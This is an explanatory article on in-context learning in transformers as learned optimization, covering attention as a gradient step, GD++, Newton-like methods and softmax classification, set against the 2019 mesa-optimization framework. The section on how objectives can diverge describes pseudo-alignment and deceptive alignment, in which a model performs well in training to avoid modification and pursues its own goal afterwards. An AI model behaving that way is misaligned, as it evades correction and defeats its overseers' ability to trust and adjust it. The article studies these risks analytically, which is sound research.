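# Transformers as learned optimizers: what in-context learning research shows about mesa-optimization

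## Learned optimizers, in-context learning and the inner alignment worry

Mesa-optimization occurs when training, itself an optimization process, produces a machine learning model that runs an optimization process of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to describe a safety problem: the model's objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on. They expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Within a few years, researchers studying how language models pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt found small networks that run something close to a learning algorithm as they process their input. Some of these researchers call this mesa-optimization too. How much of the 2019 worry applies to those networks depends on what exactly they compute.

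### How a transformer reads, and how training sets its weights

Most language models are transformers. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call this architecture the de facto standard for processing sequences. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also encodes the token's position, then revises these vectors through a series of layers.

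Within a layer, attention is the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector with a matrix of weights. To update position $t$, it takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at every position up to $t$, which gives a similarity score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

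$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r)}$$

*Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes (Hanada, 2026), illustrates the effect with a made-up example about the 1962 Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA. If a text about the prize mentions Rosalind Franklin, the output at the word "Crick" includes 0.17 times the value vector for "Franklin". The output vector for "Crick" therefore carries a trace of topics, such as sexism in science, that would be absent if the text named only the three male laureates. Theorists often leave out the softmax, which reduces the output to a sum of products, $\sum_s (q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s$. This is called linear attention, and it is far easier to analyse exactly.

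A layer usually runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors it received. Each layer can therefore add a small correction to a running estimate, which makes a stack of layers a natural place to look for an iterative algorithm. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from input to output, with the weights fixed. In a language model, it ends with a probability for every possible next token.

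Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, summed over a large amount of text. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its slope with respect to every weight and moving each weight a little way downhill, $\Delta\theta=-\epsilon\,\partial J/\partial\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the step size.

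Suppose a model has a single weight, $w$, and must fit the rule $y=wx$ to two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). Least squares chooses the $w$ that minimizes the sum of squared errors, which here gives the loss $5(w-2)^2$. At $w=0$ the loss is 20 and its slope is −20, so with a step size of 0.05, the first step moves $w$ to 1, where the loss is 5. The next step moves it to 1.5, where the loss is 1.25, and further steps bring $w$ closer to the correct value, 2. Training a large model is the same procedure with billions of weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

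### Learning from the prompt

In 2020 it became clear that a network can still learn after its weights are frozen, at least in a loose sense of "learn". In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, a few worked examples of a task in the prompt and let it continue the text. They called this in-context learning. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give a short example: "hello->bonjour thank you->merci goodbye->". The sensible continuation is "au revoir". The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, so the model has to infer the relation from the first two pairs and apply it to "goodbye".

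Examples in the prompt improved GPT-3's performance without any gradient updates to its weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. (Brown and colleagues typically allowed between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the context window.) Adding examples often raised scores more for larger models.

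How the model uses the examples is much less clear. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch or recognizes one from its training. GPT-3's training data included plenty of French, so two word pairs may only trigger an ability it already has. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work in which models performed accurately even though the answers in the prompt were random, which looks a lot like recognition.

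For a cleaner test, an experimenter can put the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) in a prompt, followed by 3, and ask the model for the missing value. If the rule changes with every prompt, the model can't recall the answer from training, so something in the forward pass has to do the fitting that gradient descent did above. Much of the research on in-context learning uses prompts like this one, and in the simplest case a single attention layer carries out a step of gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, still lists the mechanism of in-context learning in large language models as an open question. It describes one camp of researchers who hold that models learn to execute algorithms during training and then run them on the prompt.

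Researchers also use "in-context learning" in different senses. Lampinen and colleagues count any case where earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions, including following instructions and even working out what "it" refers to in a sentence. Most theoretical work uses a narrower sense, in which a model gets better at a task from examples or data in the prompt with no change to its weights.

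### Learning on two time scales

In-context learning is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) defines meta-learning as extracting higher-level knowledge and strategies from many distinct but related tasks, so that a model can adapt to a new one with little data. A slow outer loop changes the weights over many tasks, and a fast inner loop adapts to the task at hand. In older meta-learning systems, an engineer often wrote the inner loop by hand and let the outer loop tune its settings. With in-context learning, nobody writes the inner loop, and it exists only implicitly in the model's parameters, as *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) points out.

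The idea is older than large language models. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a state along. They used reinforcement learning, which trains from rewards, across many environments, and gave the network its own past observations, actions and rewards as input. This slow learning algorithm encoded a fast one in the network's weights, and the network's activations held the fast algorithm's state while it adapted to a new environment. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports a similar system and stresses that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the one that trained it, for instance in its effective learning rate or how it explores.

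The safety question arises from that difference. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on how neural networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, equates the inner loop with mesa-optimization and cites Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for the term. This is convenient but a little hasty. An inner loop that learns faster than the outer one differs from it in method, whereas the 2019 paper was chiefly about a difference in objectives and defined an optimizer more strictly.

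### What counts as a learned optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search and is instead the result of a search by a human. They say much the same of ordinary image classifiers, which are optimized for low error during training but generally don't optimize anything themselves.

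So the definition concerns what happens inside a system, and behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. Hubinger defended this choice in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that two models can behave identically in training, one through search and the other through a collection of heuristics, and then generalize quite differently, so predicting what they will do elsewhere requires knowing which is which. But the definition is hard to apply. The 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and researchers disagree about whether in-context learners satisfy this one.

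The base optimizer is the training procedure, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the loss or reward it optimizes. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above), and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose its outputs. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, described by the algorithm it runs, and not to a separate agent inside it.

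Two alignment problems result. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the developers want. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A short formula shows why the inner problem does not take care of itself:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

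Training selects the weights $\theta$ whose behaviour $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. The model selects its behaviour using the mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Since $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear in the left-hand expression, training influences it only through the model's behaviour in the situations that training contains.

### How the objectives can match in training and then part

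The paper's toy case is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent is rewarded for reaching a door. An agent with the objective "reach a door" and an agent with the objective "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the training score can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call a model like this pseudo-aligned. It differs from an ordinary failure to generalize because the model keeps its skill in the new setting but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

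"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes several ways a model can perform well in training while optimizing something other than the base objective. In proxy alignment, the model optimizes something that correlates with the base objective in training. A cleaning robot might maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which works well until it learns to scatter the dust and sweep again. Or it might maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and later find the soil in a potted plant. In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly and learns an imperfect copy. In suboptimality alignment, the model behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence might clean diligently because its world model wrongly represents the dirt it removes as destroyed. It would stop cleaning if that error were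 corrected.

Training could settle on a proxy partly because the training data usually fit many objectives, most of which are not the base objective. Proxies can also take less computation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes more computation than simply avoiding pain. They say the analogy would not stand up to close scrutiny, and that seems right, since evolution acts on DNA while gradient descent acts directly on the weights.

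The extreme case is deceptive alignment. Here a model has an objective that differs from the base objective and knows something about its own training. It performs well on the base objective so that training will not modify it, then pursues its own objective once the threat of modification has passed. This requires an objective that extends beyond a single weight update, and a network that fits a line to the numbers in one prompt shows no sign of having such an objective.

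### Why training might produce optimizers

The main argument of Hubinger and colleagues is that search copes well with variety. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of candidates, and suppose that a model will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a model that does $x$ bits of search for itself whenever it runs, and spread the remainder over the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

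$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. Suppose, to put in a number, that every bit of search at run time costs 100 bits to build. Building it pays as soon as there are more than 100 situations, because 100 bits of tuning spread over more than 100 situations come to less than one bit each.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is probably that every situation needs a completely separate policy, since real situations overlap and a good heuristic can serve many of them. Still, the argument fits in-context learning rather well. If every prompt contains a newly drawn rule, $N$ is practically unlimited, so training cannot tune the model for each rule in advance, and a model that fits the rule as it reads has a large advantage.

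A second argument, based on compression, is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a procedure for solving any maze can have a shorter description than a list of all the turns in one long maze. Large models have more room for such a procedure. A model that predicts human writing may also benefit from representing how people plan and choose, and could reuse that machinery for its own planning.

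Other considerations make learned optimizers less likely. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it will find an optimizer only if a half-built one already improves the loss. Search takes time, so any limit on computation favours ready-made heuristics. A single forward pass is limited by its fixed number of layers, although a model that writes out its reasoning can get around this by running many passes. Search also has little benefit on narrow tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a few rules.

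None of this was evidence that real models contained optimizers. The paper names the two meta-learning systems of 2016 as the closest existing research, and relies on their creators' claims about the learning procedure inside them. Nobody could look inside a network well enough to check for an optimizer. Asked on AXRP how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger replied "I have no idea" and guessed that most were not.

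### Two questions that come apart

Hubinger and colleagues mainly ask under what circumstances learned models will be optimizers and, when a model is one, what its objective will be. We could answer the first question and still know little about the second, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a network could run a textbook optimization algorithm on exactly the objective its developers intended, which would be mesa-optimization with no inner alignment problem.

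Most research on in-context learning bears on when optimizers arise. A typical experiment trains a small transformer on problems whose best solution is known, then compares its outputs or weights with a known algorithm. These experiments provide evidence about the model's internal computation that was missing in 2019. They provide less evidence about objectives, because experimenters usually choose tasks where a good objective is easy to name.

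The term "mesa-objective" adds to the confusion. In the prompt with (1, 2), (2, 4) and 3, the forward pass may reduce the squared error on the two complete pairs, and papers on in-context learning call that loss the mesa-objective. A more neutral name is the in-context objective. It differs from the base objective even when everything works as intended. The base objective measures the error on the final query, here 3, averaged over a huge number of prompts, while the in-context objective measures the error on the examples within one prompt. The in-context objective also need not be a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense, which requires the model to use it to select among possible outputs.

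To assess any claim that a trained network optimizes something, we therefore also need to know three things. The first is which quantity the network improves, and over what set of candidates. The second is where that objective came from. A designer may have built it into the architecture, the prompt may supply it, or it may have arisen in training without anyone specifying it. The third is whether the objective can diverge from the base objective, and on what inputs the difference would show.

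## One attention layer trained on regression performs a gradient step

Much of the evidence that a forward pass can contain a learning algorithm comes from one kind of test. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) built prompts out of numbers. For each prompt, they drew 20 random weights that define a linear rule. They then drew a series of random inputs, each a list of 20 numbers, and computed the answers with the rule. The model had to predict each answer from its input and the input-answer pairs before it. It used the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and trained from scratch on 32 million of these prompts and no text.

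The rules contain no noise, so least squares recovers a rule exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Recall from training can't explain this accuracy, because even the best match among the 32 million training rules would have left an error of about 0.2, and a model trained on only 10,000 different rules did about as well. The same training method also worked when the rules were small neural networks or decision trees.

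So the model fits the rule as it processes the examples, but its outputs alone don't show how. Garg and colleagues compared the transformer with simpler methods, including one that multiplies each input by its answer and averages the products to estimate the rule. That method is a single step of gradient descent from a starting weight of zero, and it did far worse than the transformer. The 12-layer model must therefore do more than take one step, though a one-layer model might not.

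### How attention can equal a gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which first appeared in 2022, shows what a single layer of linear attention can compute. Each token in the paper's prompts holds both an input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i$, except the last, which holds the query input $x_q$ and a zero in place of the answer.

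Suppose we want to fit a linear model, $y=Wx$, to the $N$ examples in the prompt. The in-context objective is the squared error on those examples:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

(The example in the previous section used the plain sum of squared errors. Dividing by $2N$ only changes what counts as a large or small learning rate.) One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

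$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the term $Wx_i$ disappears and the new weights are simply $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$. Applying them to the query gives the prediction

$$\hat y_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

Linear attention computes a sum of the same form, $\sum_s (q\cdot k_s)\,v_s$. The two sums are equal if the query vector is $x_q$, the key for each example is $x_i$ and the value is $y_i$ times $\eta/N$. Simple weight matrices produce these vectors. The query and key matrices copy the input half of each token and erase the answer half, the value matrix does the reverse, and a final matrix multiplies the result by $\eta/N$. The learning rate is therefore part of the network's weights. The construction in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, from the same year, needed several layers to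 carry out one gradient step.

Stacking layers gives more steps. The layer never stores $W$. Instead it changes the data, replacing each answer $y_j$ in the prompt with $y_j-\Delta W x_j$, the part of the answer that the fitted rule does not yet explain. The next layer fits these leftovers, exactly as a second gradient step would, and the query token accumulates the corrections. (In the original construction the accumulated value comes out with its sign reversed, and a last multiplication by −1 fixes this.)

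### A worked example, inside and outside the training range

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3. The average of answer times input is $(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)/2=5$. With a learning rate of 0.4, one gradient step from zero moves the weight to $0.4\times5=2$, so the prediction is $2\times3=6$.

The attention layer does these operations in a different order. It first multiplies the query by each input, which gives the similarity scores 3 and 6. It then weights the answers by these scores and adds them, $2\cdot3+4\cdot6=30$, and multiplies the sum by $\eta/N=0.2$. The result is again 6, but the layer never computes the weight 2.

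A single step is enough here because the learning rate, 0.4, is exactly one divided by the average squared input, 2.5. With a rate of 0.2, the first layer would reach a weight of 1, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer would then add 0.5, giving the same weights, 1 and then 1.5, as the earlier example of gradient descent.

If the learning rate stays at 0.4 but the pairs change to (3, 6) and (4, 8), the rule is still $y=2x$, and least squares would still find it. But the average of answer times input is now 25, so the step moves the weight to 10, and the prediction for 3 is 30. The in-context loss rises from 25 to 400. A second step at the same rate would move the weight even further from 2, to −30.

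Training set the step size for one range of inputs, and the weights are frozen, so the network can't adjust it for inputs outside that range. The maze agent in the previous section keeps its skill and applies it to the wrong goal, whereas this network's procedure still has the form of a step towards lower squared error but fails to lower the error.

### Evidence that training finds this solution

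A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts containing 10 examples, each with 10 inputs, and drew a new rule for every prompt. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent from zero, with only the learning rate adjustable.

On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer and the gradient step made almost the same predictions. Their sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when one of the query's inputs changes, also matched. A linear model's sensitivities are its fitted weights, so the two had fitted nearly the same rule to each prompt.

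Two different algorithms could still agree on all of this, so the next comparison was between the weights. The trained matrices looked like the constructed ones after a correction for scale, which is needed because doubling one product of matrices and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. A network with the average of the trained and constructed weights performed as well as either, whereas averaging two networks that work in different ways usually produces one that performs much worse.

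The researchers also tested prompts unlike those in training by widening the range of the inputs, scaling up the rules, and drawing inputs from new distributions. The loss of the trained layer and the loss of the gradient step rose together. When the researchers applied the same layer repeatedly, which it had not been trained for, it diverged, and so did gradient descent. Shrinking each update to 75% of its size stopped both from diverging, and their losses then fell in parallel over 50 repetitions. These shared failures are perhaps the most persuasive evidence that the layer performs a gradient step, because a network that had found some other way to produce good answers in the training range would probably not fail in the same way outside it. The match was poor when the layer was trained on 128 different tasks and nearly perfect with more than 2,048.

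Von Oswald and colleagues call such trained networks mesa-optimizers and cite the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They mean that the network fits a model by gradient descent in its forward pass, which is a looser requirement than that paper's definition. There is a very good case that a single linear attention layer meets this looser requirement. Its mesa-objective is the squared error on the examples, and the candidates are linear rules. That objective is unsurprising, because the experimenters trained the layer on squared error, generated every prompt from a linear rule, and packed each input and answer into one token.

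In an appendix to the same paper, von Oswald and colleagues note that a single gradient step from zero is equivalent to kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts by adding up the known answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. What one layer does could therefore be described as either. They prefer the gradient descent description because it extends to several layers, where each layer works on the errors left by the last. That seems a fair argument, but it means that the evidence for preferring gradient descent has to come from deeper networks.

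### GD++ and the limits of the match

Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent. A network that applied one trained layer twice beat two gradient steps, even when the steps used a tuned learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues reproduced the network's behaviour with a variant of gradient descent they named GD++.

The variant addresses a well-known weakness. If the inputs vary a lot in one direction and little in another, the loss is steep along the first and shallow along the second. A learning rate low enough to avoid overshooting in the steep direction makes very slow progress in the shallow one. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest is the condition number, $\kappa$, and gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to it. GD++ reduces the ratio by transforming the inputs along with the answers:

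$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, and $\gamma$ is one extra number to tune. The attention layer can transform the inputs this way in the same pass as the gradient step, because $XX^{\top}x_j$ is a sum of inputs weighted by their similarity to $x_j$. The transformation changes a curvature of $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. If the curvatures are 10 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.05, they become 2.5 and about 0.9, so the condition number falls from 10 to less than 3 and the next gradient step can be much larger. In trained two-layer networks, the values of $\gamma$ were close to those that minimize the condition number for the training tasks.

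For networks that reuse one layer, the evidence remains strong. Their predictions match GD++, and averaging the trained and constructed weights still produces a network that works. The evidence is weaker for networks of five layers with separate weights, where the match requires fitting a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agree almost perfectly within the training range but less well far outside it, and averaging the weights raises the loss. The researchers suspected that they needed a better correction for scale, since scales in one layer can compensate for those in another. They may be right, but the conclusion for these networks rests on behaviour rather than weights.

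Standard transformer components also make the layer resemble gradient descent less closely. A single softmax head could not perform as well as one gradient step. When its scores are small, softmax behaves like linear attention plus a constant, which adds an offset to the prediction. Two heads can cancel this offset by subtraction, and the weights of a trained two-head layer showed this cancellation, but the layer still performed slightly worse than a gradient step. Layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position, also reduced both the performance and the resemblance to gradient descent.

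Real text also doesn't come in input-answer pairs. When inputs and answers were separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to join each input to the answer beside it in the first layer, a step called token binding, and to take one gradient step in the second. This worked only when the first layer used softmax. Transformers trained to predict every next element of a sequence have to link inputs to answers in separate tokens at every position.

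### What training provably converges to

In 2023, three groups proved some of what these experiments suggested, all for a single layer of linear attention. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) identified weights that minimize the training loss and showed that these weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix multiplies the gradient so that the step size can differ by direction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves a similar result for every set of weights that minimizes the loss.

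A minimum can exist without training ever reaching it, particularly as this loss is not convex (it isn't a simple bowl). Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training does reach it, under some idealizations. They assumed an unlimited supply of prompts, infinitely small training steps, and a particular kind of starting point that keeps the two matrix products in balance. The trained layer then predicts

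$$\hat y_q=x_q^{\top}\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I$$

where $M$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $N$ is the number in each training prompt, and $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The sum on the right is the familiar gradient step from zero, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ replaces the learning rate.

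With ten independent inputs of variance 1 and ten examples per prompt, $\Gamma^{-1}$ amounts to a learning rate of $1/2.1$, or about 0.48. With 1,000 examples, it rises to 0.99. The best step is smaller for short prompts because they give a less reliable estimate of the gradient. The network gets the regression rule from the prompt, but its weights fix the step size based on what was typical in training.

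This also means that the failure in the worked example is general. Zhang and colleagues show that if the examples' inputs grow by a factor of $c$, the prediction becomes too large by a factor of $c^2$, whereas least squares is unaffected. Training on prompts with many different input scales doesn't fix this for a single linear layer, because the layer still has only one $\Gamma$. In one such case, its predictions averaged a third of the correct value. GPT-2-style networks did better with varied scales, but were still less accurate than least squares on the largest ones. Their errors also jumped when a prompt was longer than any in training.

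Results for several layers are more limited. Most of Ahn and colleagues' multi-layer results concern critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero but the loss need not be at its minimum. One of these points corresponds to GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions. Their three-layer networks settled near the predicted points, with a loss close to zero. For looped linear transformers, which reuse one layer, *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites a later proof that the best such network takes several preconditioned gradient steps and that idealized training converges to it quickly.

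### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

In late 2023, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues) offered a rival account. It re-examined the 12-layer softmax model of Garg and colleagues and argued that the model improves its answer much too fast to be using gradient descent.

Their comparison was with iterative Newton, a second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Let $S$ be the matrix $X^{\top}X$, where the rows of $X$ are now the inputs. Least squares needs the inverse of $S$, and iterative Newton starts from a rough guess $M_0$ at this inverse and refines it:

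$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$$

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is just $1^2+2^2=5$, and the fitted weight is $10M_k$, because the answers times the inputs add up to 10. If both methods start from a weight of 1, and gradient descent uses the step size from the previous section, they proceed as follows:

| Updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
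| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the error, while each step of iterative Newton squares the relative error, roughly doubling the number of correct digits. In general, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps to reach an error of $\epsilon$, and iterative Newton needs only about $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$.

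To measure the transformer's progress at each layer, Fu and colleagues froze it and trained a separate readout to turn each layer's vectors into a prediction. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient steps, produced errors most similar to each layer's. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

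In a harder test, the inputs had a condition number of 100, and the steep and shallow directions changed from prompt to prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on easy data.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in deep models, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because it compares predictions and does not identify the algorithm in the weights. Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, but their construction performs one iteration per layer, so it doesn't explain a trained model that performs three per layer. BFGS, which also uses curvature, showed a similar pattern, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method.

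The dispute is narrower than it first seemed, because the proofs for the single linear layer hold and *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) shows that GD++, despite its name, is itself a second-order method. GD++ repeatedly transforms the inputs, which amounts to approximating the inverse of $S$ without computing it explicitly. With suitable settings, it solves least squares in a number of steps that grows as $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$, the same rate as iterative Newton. Fu and colleagues added a footnote that counts this result as support for their own position.

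Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) recovered such a method from trained weights in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case, without giving the networks an equation to solve or an algorithm to copy. They worked through the algebra of the trained layers and found the same update rule in three settings, including one that limits how much computation attention can do. They also proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate on full data.

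Whether a transformer learns gradient descent or Newton's method matters less for the question of learned objectives than for predicting failures. Both methods reduce the squared error on the examples in the prompt, though at different speeds. But an algorithm that measures curvature from the prompt can adapt its steps to unfamiliar inputs, while a single layer with a frozen step size can't.

### Softmax attention and classification

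The early results relied heavily on linear attention and squared error, but language models use softmax attention and learn to choose among discrete tokens. Research in 2025 and 2026 has closed part of this gap.

For regression, the softmax results largely confirm what von Oswald and colleagues saw. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that training a single softmax layer with at least two heads leads to something close to a gradient step with the bias removed. This multi-head layer outperforms a single head and, unlike linear attention, also works on prompts longer than those in training. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention approaches linear attention as the prompt gets longer, so the convergence proof for linear attention also applies to softmax attention in that limit.

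Classification makes more of a difference. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) gave one-layer models 100 labelled points from five classes and asked for the label of another point. The positions of the classes changed with every prompt. The models trained on cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct label, which is also the loss used for language models. A linear attention layer again learned one gradient step, this time on cross-entropy.

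A softmax layer mostly learned a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a curved function instead of a linear one. In effect, each example votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more the closer it is to the query:

$$\hat y_q=\operatorname{softmax}\Big(c_\eta\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{\,x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{\,x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is a list with a 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere. Two numbers describe the trained layer: the width $\sigma$, which sets how quickly votes fade with distance, and the overall strength $c_\eta$. The denominator acts as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt, since it shrinks the step when many examples lie near the query. Dragutinović and colleagues studied these features separately and found that the learned width accounts for most of the gain in accuracy over linear attention, while the adaptive rate makes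 the model's confidence more appropriate. In some runs on a linear classification task, the layer instead learned to pick out the most distant examples and rule out their labels.

So the gradient descent description still holds after the change to softmax and classification, at least for one layer. But the word "optimizer" seems to add less the more the computation looks like a vote among similar examples. As with kernel smoothing, the gradient descent and voting descriptions are both correct, and a single step isn't enough to choose between them.

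Repeated steps make the optimizer description more natural. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) have the model output the fitted rule instead of an answer to a query. They show that each softmax layer can perform exactly one step of normalized gradient descent, which here divides the gradient by the current loss. Softmax suits this because, on the exponential loss they use, an example's weight in the gradient grows exponentially with how badly the rule misclassifies it, and softmax produces these exponential weights already divided by their sum.

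Zhang and Cao then trained a single layer to imitate one ordinary gradient step and applied it repeatedly. The step it learned was normalized, unlike the one it was trained to imitate, presumably because softmax always normalizes. When the layer is applied enough times to separable data, the rule approaches the one with the widest margin between the two classes. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) instead gets repeated steps by letting the model write out intermediate estimates of the rule and read them back in.

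Both routes avoid the hardest case, an ordinary deep transformer whose layers all train together. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reviews the proofs about how softmax attention trains and finds that nearly all concern a single layer. The two exceptions it identifies analyze models whose layers train one at a time. So the claim that training produces a particular optimization algorithm in deep softmax models still depends on experiments like those of Fu and colleagues.

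## Transformers trained to predict sequences fit a model as they read

In the regression experiments, the training task was to learn from examples, so a network that ignored its examples would have scored badly. Language models train on ordinary text, in which nothing marks some tokens as inputs and others as answers. If a learning algorithm appears in a model trained this way, the experimenters didn't ask for it, and training has produced the objective that the algorithm optimizes.

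Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* by training transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence. On their synthetic tasks, they found that the forward pass fits a model of the sequence as it goes along, and that the fitting closely resembles the gradient-based methods of the previous section.

### A new system in every sequence

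The sequences came from simulated dynamical systems, which are rules that turn a current state into the next one. In the simplest task, the state $s_t$ is a list of 10 numbers, and the next state is $Ws_t$ plus a little noise. $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. The model reads 50 states in order and predicts the next one at every position, and the loss is the squared error summed over all positions.

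In the second task, the true state has 15 numbers, but the model receives only 5 mixtures of them. In the third task, a small neural network transforms the state before $W$ multiplies it, so the dynamics are nonlinear.

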